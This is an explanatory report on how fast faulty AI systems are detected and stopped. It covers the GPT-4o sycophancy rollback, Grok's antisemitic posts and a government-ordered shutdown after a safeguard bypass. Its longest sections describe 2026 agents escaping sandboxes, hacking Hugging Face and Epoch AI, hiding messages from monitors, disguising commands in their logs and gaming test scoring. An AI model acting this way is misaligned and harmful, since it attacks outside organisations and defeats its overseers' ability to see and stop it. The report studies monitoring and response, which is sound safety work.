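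A fast answer that is sometimes wrong can still save time if engineers can check it quickly. Suppose the software takes 45 seconds, checking its answer takes five minutes, and engineers who find the answer wrong then need 126 minutes for diagnosis, as Cloudflare's staff did in November 2025. With 85.6% accuracy, diagnosis takes about 24 minutes on average. Under these assumptions, the software saves time if it is right more than about 5% of the time. The danger is that engineers accept a wrong answer without checking it, as control room staff did when they blamed a bubble in the pipe at Marshall.

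The 90 cases are also tidier than many real incidents. The test gives the software the period in which the failure happened, so somebody must already have detected it. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 194, most often because the period before the fault was not clean or because the data held no evidence of the fault. They also excluded cases with several faults, so Anthropic's three overlapping bugs of 2025 would probably have failed this screening. A model that gives worse answers may also leave no error messages to search.

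Scores are lower on a stricter test, *ITBench-AA* (2026), which the testing company Artificial Analysis built with IBM. It has 59 tasks. A model scores zero on an attempt if it misses any of the true causes, and loses credit for each false one it adds. The best score was 47% in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads a later Artificial Analysis list with 56.2%. Longer investigations did not raise scores. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 46% while averaging 31 turns per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% with 83 turns. Models that investigated longer tended to blame symptoms that had merely appeared at the same time.

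Sometimes a model names the right cause of a failure without having the evidence for it. GPT-5 did this in about 30% of the 754 cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026). This matters little if the remedy is a harmless restart, but a manager deciding whether to shut down a profitable service also needs the evidence. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) lists invented alerts and logs among the errors models make. A high average score may not carry over to a particular company either. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examined three families of tests and warns against assuming that the overall winner is the best choice for one's own system.

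### Containing the harm

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery after harm has been detected. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent on a Linux computer learns that it has caused harm and has 15 or 50 steps to put it right. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of confidential employee data in a public chat channel.

Li and colleagues asked for prompt containment but did not report how long it took. The language model that judged the attempts used four criteria, including "timeliness of containment", on which an agent earns full marks if it acts as soon as it identifies the threat. The published results cover only which attempts the judges preferred overall, apart from a remark that unaided agents produced slow fixes. One run through all 50 tasks took 16 hours on a single machine, or about 19 minutes per task, probably including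 set-up. The agent may have contained the harm well before the end of each task. One human judge noted that two agents had sent a correction, one 13 seconds into its video and the other 19 seconds.

AIR's responses took much less than 19 minutes, partly because its rules specified what the agent should do, whereas Li and colleagues' agents had to make a plan. Those agents did better when a model wrote ten plans and another model, trained on people's choices, picked one. The researchers estimated that people would prefer the result to an unaided agent's 67% of the time. Writing and comparing plans takes time, but urgent containment can come first. If an agent has installed malicious software that is attacking other computers, the agent can disconnect the machine from the network at once and decide afterwards whether to clean it or reinstall everything.

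People seem to want that order too. Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons of written recovery plans. Each extra point for speed on a five-point scale raised the odds that people would choose a plan by about 29%, and each extra point for thoroughness lowered them by about 27%. These are averages, and the participants only imagined the harm. Two people judging the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance.

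### Failures that nobody has described

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) argues that agents need automatic monitors that can halt them or alert a person while they work. The need is greatest when the stakes are high, the action can't be undone, and the agent can choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. The authors concede that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agent, and that a poorly tuned monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures.

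Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that restricting an agent beforehand works only for predictable failures, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest. AIR gives little support for the second claim, because its rules describe predicted failures. Its check times show how quickly a monitor can recognise a hazard that has already been described. A company might still take weeks to notice a hazard nobody had predicted.

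Researchers could test this directly by writing rules for nine of the robot's ten kinds of hazard and counting how many incidents of the tenth kind AIR catches. A company could also run a monitor on its agents' real work for a few weeks without letting it stop anything. That would measure false alarms over perhaps 100,000 tasks instead of 85, and users' complaints would reveal some of the failures the monitor missed.

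Such a trial requires good records, because a monitor cannot react to an action that was not recorded. In a later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, the Partnership on AI found that the software that companies use to build agents does not consistently produce the records that monitoring needs.

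## Faulty AI models rolled back or withdrawn from service

AIR could halt a faulty agent within seconds because its designers had built in the halt. In publicly reported cases of harm from AI, a built-in halt is rare, and usually nobody stops the system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's catalogue of public reports. He excluded 187 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

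### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing interrupted the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32 cases.

These figures depend on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and resumed its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of use within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because he excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete. But he does count Uber's suspension of its test programme after the fatal crash in Tempe, where the harm was also complete. If he also counted the mall's decision as a slow stop, the share of systems eventually halted would probably be higher than 20%.

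Perez studied what stopped each system rather than how long stopping it took, so he gives no typical duration for any stage. He does mention a few durations, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016.

Stops were more common for more autonomous systems, occurring in 18% of incidents with tools that only return an output, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The difference remained after Perez controlled for the type of harm. He cannot tell whether institutions are more wary of autonomous systems or those systems are more dangerous. The two language models also disagreed more often about a system's autonomy than about what stopped it.

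Perez also judged whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. He found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle. By his classification, an available stop went unused in 340 cases, legal authority was missing in 506, and technology was missing in 126. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Courts heard challenges to it, but neither they nor anyone else halted it.

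The pattern was reversed for agentic systems, where technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. Twenty-three of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots, and only six were software agents. Technology was also missing in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm. Eighteen of those 51 cases involved chatbots and similar programs, and most of the 18 concerned self-harm or bad medical advice.

The large share of legal gaps depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because the main thing missing is a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. The rule also determined the classification in some cases where a company's own system produced the content, including posts by the chatbot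 Grok, and the company could have switched the system off.

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez settled many disagreements himself or by preset rules, and resolved the rest against his own thesis. Resolving those the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed five.

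The models read at most eight reports per incident, so they could miss a stop that came after journalists had lost interest. Companies have little reason to publicise faults they catch quietly, so the database probably contains too few early stops.

### An over-flattering update to ChatGPT

Companies occasionally publish accounts with the dates and times needed to measure the stages. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

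Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The company released the model, a decision it later called a mistake.

The trial with users was a poor test for this fault. Many people enjoy flattery, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a more flattering model could easily score better. A CUSUM monitor set to detect a rise in thumbs-down ratings might have moved further from its alarm threshold as the fault got worse.

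OpenAI staff watched usage and feedback for two days after releasing the GPT-4o update, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025).

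The episode lasted about five days, with detection taking about three and the rollback one. The staff rolled the model back before they had fully diagnosed the fault. On 2 May they were still working out how several changes that had each looked like an improvement had combined to produce the flattery.

Each day mattered because ChatGPT had so many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million a week, which means at least 70 million on an average day, though not all of them used GPT-4o. The new prompt began to help about two days before the rollback finished.

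### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention it on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the code around the model added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. One told it not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began posting antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler.

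xAI staff noticed on the morning of 8 July and started investigating, according to the company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. They disabled the chatbot on X after the update had been live for 16 hours, or at about 3 p.m. xAI gave no exact time for the discovery. If it came between 6 a.m. and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours, which leaves 3 to 9 hours for everything else. The users who saw the posts did some of the detecting. A message from Grok's account, quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), thanked X's millions of users for helping the company identify the problem quickly.

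xAI's engineers looked for the sentences responsible by running *ablations*, removing one part at a time to see what changed. It is unclear whether they did this before or after disabling Grok. If they did it before, the posts needlessly continued during the search.

The diagnosis may also have been incomplete. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model (Maginative, 2025). If he was right, deleting the outdated instructions removed the trigger but not the model's tendency to produce such posts.

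Disabling Grok prevented new replies, but the old ones stayed on X until somebody deleted them. xAI was still working on the deletions about three hours later.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government, rather than the developer, decided that a model should stop. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, was released only to a small group of organisations that protect computer systems and infrastructure.

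| Eastern time, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have found a way round Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1:00 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and allow it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The government's order reaches Anthropic |
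| 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| 12 June, about 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable |
| Late June | The government lets Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives most of the times for 11 and 12 June and attributes the 90-minute deadline to a source at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. The outage tracker IsDown (2026) lists the status notice at 00:50 UTC, or 8:50 p.m. Eastern time.

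The order barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Perez explains that the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Actuation took 4 hours and 39 minutes if it ended when users lost access at about 10 p.m., or 3 hours and 29 minutes if it ended with the status notice. Disabling the models for everyone was probably also the quickest way to comply, since checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people would have taken far longer.

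Unless Anthropic could have worked much faster, it would have missed the 90-minute deadline even if it had agreed at once. But the company may have had a faster method reserved for emergencies, or it may have used the afternoon to prepare. Its representatives spent part of that Friday arguing against the decision, so the hours after 1 p.m. belong partly to the decision stage.

The decision took much longer than the actuation. If Amazon made its first call at 8 p.m. on Thursday, more than 21 hours passed before the order arrived. Accounts of those hours differ. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models within 24 hours and that Anthropic refused. Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the administration's call only after about an hour and a quarter.

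The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Nolan (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to obtain restricted information about cyberattacks, and that the government was also worried about unauthorised access from China. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was out of proportion to the findings.

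A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials also claimed the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). The government has not published the order or any specific finding behind it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the alarm justified the shutdown.

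An accurate estimate of the shutdown's cost would include the restart. Fable was offline for 19 days, and access returned only after Anthropic had trained a *classifier*, a program that sorts requests, to block the method Amazon had found. Anthropic and the government also needed that time to agree on how to handle future models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The prospect of such a long shutdown, like a slow search for the cause, makes a company more reluctant to stop a system.

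### What sets the speed of a hosted stop

A *hosted* model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach it over the internet. To shut it down, the developer can set the servers that receive requests to refuse any for that model. A rollback takes more work, because engineers have to load the earlier version onto enough machines and move users to it. This may explain why OpenAI's rollback took a day and Anthropic's shutdown took an evening.

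Engineers usually move users back to the earlier version in steps, as they do with a new release. If they move 5% at a time and watch each step for an hour, the rollback takes 20 hours. Watching for 15 minutes cuts this to five hours, but engineers may miss an overload that builds up slowly, like the one that delayed Google's recovery in June 2025. They could move everyone at once if the earlier version were already running on spare machines, which is expensive for a large model. A new system prompt takes effect sooner because the model stays loaded.

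A shutdown also increases traffic to other models, because many users will switch. IsDown lists elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, about when users lost access to Fable. The extra traffic may have caused these errors, but Claude models had similar errors on most other days that week.

Developers also sell access through cloud companies, which then have to act too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon Web Services told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. A model is fully off only when the slowest seller has finished. If a developer needs one hour and its three resellers need two, three and six, the model is not fully off for six hours. Axios' time of 10 p.m. may therefore be too early for some resellers. Resellers can also delay a restart.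 Amazon was still working to bring Fable back to Bedrock, its service for AI models, when the model had already returned elsewhere, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

When an operator stops a model while users are in the middle of tasks, it can refuse new sessions and let existing ones finish, but an agent on a six-hour job may then do harm for up to six more hours. Cutting off existing sessions ends the harm sooner but may leave work half done. If a chatbot is giving dangerous advice, the operator loses little by ending every conversation at once. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that on 12 June running sessions began to fail and new requests fell back to other models, but this is thin evidence for what happened inside customers' systems.

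Customers' own software can complicate the stop. A customer's program may request a model by a general name that refers to different models over time, or switch automatically to a second model when the first is unavailable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to check for such arrangements, and for suppliers who might keep sending requests to a suspended model. Those requests cannot reach a model that nobody is running, so they delay the halt only if some reseller has not yet switched it off. Automatic switching can also put a model into use that the customer has not tested. For example, a hospital may find that the triage chatbot it tested on one model has been running on another since the night before.

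### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer cannot stop a model in these ways once it has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, without sending requests that the developer could refuse. Perez also notes that a system's capabilities persist in copies and in *fine-tuned* versions, which other people have trained further.

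After a model's weights are published, the developer can still remove the download page, publish a corrected version, and ask cloud companies to stop running the old one. Suppose 10,000 people hold a copy and 95% of them delete it within a week. The remaining 500 copies still work, and their owners probably include the people who want the model for its harmful abilities. The rate of harm may drop a great deal, but the model has not been effectively halted. An order like the one of 12 June would have had little effect on published weights, because it worked by making one company switch off servers that it and its resellers controlled.

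A developer can reduce the risk of publishing the weights of a faulty model by hosting the model for a few months first, while it can still withdraw it. Users exposed the faults in GPT-4o and Grok within days, and Anthropic's 2025 bugs became clear within weeks. Hosting would not reveal what the model can do after somebody has trained it further to remove its safeguards, and some faults could take longer than a few months to notice.

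The same permanence protects people who depend on a model. Companies that had built products on Fable lost it for 19 days because of a dispute they had no part in, but they could have kept running a model whose weights they held. That would have spared them a needless interruption if the alarm was exaggerated, but left them using a dangerous model if it was justified. Holding the weights also protects users from updates they did not choose. The trouble with GPT-4o and Grok began with such updates.

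## Agents that left their bounds in 2026, stage by stage

A developer can switch off a model running on its own servers, but it first has to know that the model is doing harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI controlled the servers that ran the agents, but it did not learn that they were responsible until a week after the break-in had ended.

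OpenAI described the incident in a technical report that August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. For this test, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its public products have. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but could install software through Artifactory, a service that stores software packages inside OpenAI's network. The agents found ways to make Artifactory fetch outside pages and used its storage to leave messages for each other.

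| 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time an OpenAI team sees disallowed internet access |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym and advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 4 July, late | The agents' activity overloads Artifactory, and it goes down |
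| 5 July | After a second alert, responders take Artifactory offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
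| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitor at OpenAI raises a third alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model behind most of the intrusion and its relatives |

### Where detection ends

The length of each stage depends on which event counts as detection.

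| Onset | Detection | Time to detect | From detection to the stop on 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents reach the internet through Artifactory | About 26 May: a team sees it | Probably short | 54 days |
| 26 June: agents gain control of Artifactory | 27 June: first alert | At most 28 hours | About 22 days |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet again | 19 July: third alert | 11.5 days | 5 h 34 min |

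If detection ended on 8 July, it took 98% of the time until responders began stopping the agents, and OpenAI mainly needed better monitors. If it ended on 27 June, diagnosis and decision took about 95% of that time, and better monitors would have helped little unless staff acted on the alerts.

Counting from 27 June seems to describe the whole response better than counting from 8 July. The responders of 27 June had already found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, and the agents in July were taking the same test and misusing the same service. There is still a case for 8 July, because OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory and the agents had to find a new way out. The case for 26 May is the weakest of the three. The agents that the team saw then were working on other tasks, and OpenAI has found no evidence that their use of Hugging Face that day was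 connected to the July intrusion.

### Two decisions to carry on

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. The responders may have thought it normal for an agent to attack software during a hacking test. If so, the test supplied a harmless explanation for the alert, as the vapour bubble did at Marshall. Stopping the run would have delayed an internal test without affecting customers, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified stopping under the earlier stop-or-wait calculation.

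The discovery of 27 June also did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. When Artifactory went down a week later, they did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

The response on 5 July was much faster. Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt Artifactory running by 01:16. They had removed a login that all the agents shared, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and restricted the requests agents could make. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

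Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but another succeeded less than 36 hours later. Three failures are weak evidence that a route is closed, since an attack that works one time in ten will fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

OpenAI had closed one hole, but the agents kept looking for others. The research model behind most of the intrusion had been trained while the old message board and internet access were available. In a later review, OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to break into the surrounding computer systems had increased during the model's training, which had sometimes rewarded them. By 16:01 on 8 July, agents had set up a new message board that hid messages in folder names.

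### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face took about two days to notice and end an intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in. Staff closed the two flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. When the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which AI model had carried it out.

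Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, the last from 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to an extract from its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on the link blog skybrian-links. If the intrusion ended then, it lasted less than 58 hours from the first leak of data. Hugging Face's response may not be the only reason it stopped, because many of the agents' runs at OpenAI ended early on 12 July for unknown reasons.

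The activity at Hugging Face was easier to detect than the activity at OpenAI, because a stranger running commands on a company's production servers is plainly abnormal, while OpenAI had asked its agents to hack. Even so, the attackers had the weekend to spread. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's three alerts also came on a Saturday or a Sunday, though OpenAI does not say whether that slowed its response.

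To diagnose the incident, Hugging Face staff first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on the company's own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Organisations that expect to use AI for diagnosis should check beforehand that the model will accept attack code.

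As with the flooded cellar, the party that noticed the harm could not turn off its source. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the intruder had stolen them, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

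### After the third alert

The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Earlier agents had left a signing key and forging code in Artifactory's storage, and both remained there after those agents were blocked. Agents running on another unreleased model found them and used them to make themselves administrators again.

Much of the damage that day came after the alert at 12:03. At 14:43 agents stole more credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they controlled the machine running Artifactory, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 and deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next day.

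Actuation then took ten days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. That day OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of research models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the intrusion and of the models derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down another version, little used, that it had since discovered.

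The dangerous activity had probably ended by 20 July, so the last nine days did more to confirm that it had stopped than to reduce the danger. They also show that a company needs a complete list of its model versions and where they run. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 in an evening partly because customers reached it through a few known services, whereas researchers can leave copies of an experimental model in many places.

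### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now monitors agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in more of its training runs and tests. When a monitor flags something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the pause may come up to an hour after the flag.

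The company is also working on software to end a test when nobody answers the page, and on a tool that could halt tests company-wide by workload, agent type or task.

The new rule would have made the most difference on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. The responders had established that the alert was real but judged the activity not serious enough to stop. Under the rule, they would have had to pause the test anyway. They might still have called the alert false by arguing that hacking was the purpose of the test, much as Enbridge's staff found reasons to extend their ten-minute limit.

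On 19 July, a one-hour limit would have required a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the alert came from a tool that monitored logins and permissions, and responders only later connected it to ExploitGym, so at 13:03 they might not have known which activity to pause. The planned tool would let them stop every hacking test at once, which requires less diagnosis but interrupts more work.

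A pause also has to last long enough. OpenAI stopped its tests in early July and restarted them two days later. Its new response plan is supposed to settle who may approve a restart, but the 30-minute rule does not cover what they must know before approving one.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible, because the new message board appeared 60 hours before the first leak and the agents wrote openly about it. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

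But OpenAI's claim is about an incident it already understood, and it improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight. It also gives no false-alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flags one agent in 10,000, a test with 30,000 agents produces three false alarms, and staff have half an hour to clear each one. OpenAI could test the claim by giving outsiders a mixture of ordinary records and records of other kinds of misbehaviour, and counting what the monitors flag. A page also only notifies staff, and on 27 June a correct alert changed nothing.

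The agents could also have made the monitors' job harder. They were trying to fool the program that scored the test, and some learned to make one command look like another in their own records. METR found disguised commands in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read, and that there was little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. An agent that set out to deceive its monitors might be less open in its reasoning.

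### What outsiders checked

METR sent two of its staff and the Redwood researcher to OpenAI for six days. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 joined the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. There would have been far fewer agents to stop that evening than on 11 July, when the attack was at its height. By then the agents knew how to produce the test's answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program would check those answers.

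METR examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Its review did not cover OpenAI's response, the earlier training incidents or the attack on OpenAI's systems. The account of who saw what on 26 May and 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone, but Hugging Face's records support the dates of the intrusion.

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters, 2026) quotes a source who says monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether those tests were linked to the intrusion. OpenAI said the report had several inaccuracies but did not name them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

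A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has to accidents. METR itself has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

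### Other agents out of bounds

The dates of other incidents in 2026 are less complete. A dash marks a date that is unclear from press reports.

| Case | Onset | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | By Hugging Face about 13 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | — | 30 July |
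| Meta's agents at an outside organisation | — | — | By September |
| An agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June | — | By mid-October |
| Agents said to use Google's Gemini, at Epoch AI's website | 20 October | While the agents were still active | By 16 November |
| An OpenAI agent that wrote email-copying scripts | A few weeks before disclosure | — | 18 November |

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* says a set-up mistake left a route to the internet open in some of the year's incidents, while the models had been told they were in a simulation. Such a model might attack a real company while its reasoning described a practice target, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could find nothing wrong. An alarm for any traffic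 leaving the sandbox would not depend on what the model believed.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the FrontierMath test, tried and failed to stop agents that were targeting its website. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had asked the agents to obtain the official answers to problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on a BleepingComputer report, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, it recorded 487 messages and more than 36,000 requests to a decoy it had prepared.

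Researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the site. Some agents recognised the copy, found the real server's address and went back to it. When the researchers blocked direct access, agents tried other routes. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Ending the runs would have stopped these agents wherever they were connecting, but Epoch could only defend its own website.

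Both this case and the one at OpenAI involved tasks that agents could not solve. In ExploitGym, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. An operator could therefore watch agents on unsolved tasks most closely, or end a run after a fixed time without progress, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing misbehaviour.

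*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped tests and reached outside organisations. It also reports a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. That rate does not show how long detection takes. In the Medicare case, which happened in ordinary use, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to a government statistics portal, including non-public files, but apparently to no personal medical information, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026).

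Companies generally take much longer to disclose such incidents than OpenAI did in July. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has listed 59 public cases in which agents did harm their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. In a typical case on the list, detection therefore took at most 70 days. The list, like Mandiant's figures, leaves out undiscovered incidents. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

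Help Net Security describes a survey by the security company Trellix in which 600 security managers estimated far shorter times, about seven hours to detect an incident involving an insider and another eight to respond. Most of those incidents were caused by people. If OpenAI had detected its agents' internet access within seven hours on 8 July, it would have had nearly three days to stop them before the first leak at Hugging Face.

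In the case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts after a reset of its working memory to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that training the model to resist prompt injection caused this. The company could inspect the scripts before any email had left, whereas at Hugging Face it was investigating a theft that had already happened.

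## Time limits in the rules for markets, pipelines, cars and nuclear plants

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule for itself and can change it. Regulators have set binding time limits for stock markets, pipelines, cars and nuclear plants. Each limit covers only part of the response, so its value depends on how long the other parts take.

### Five seconds to raise an alarm

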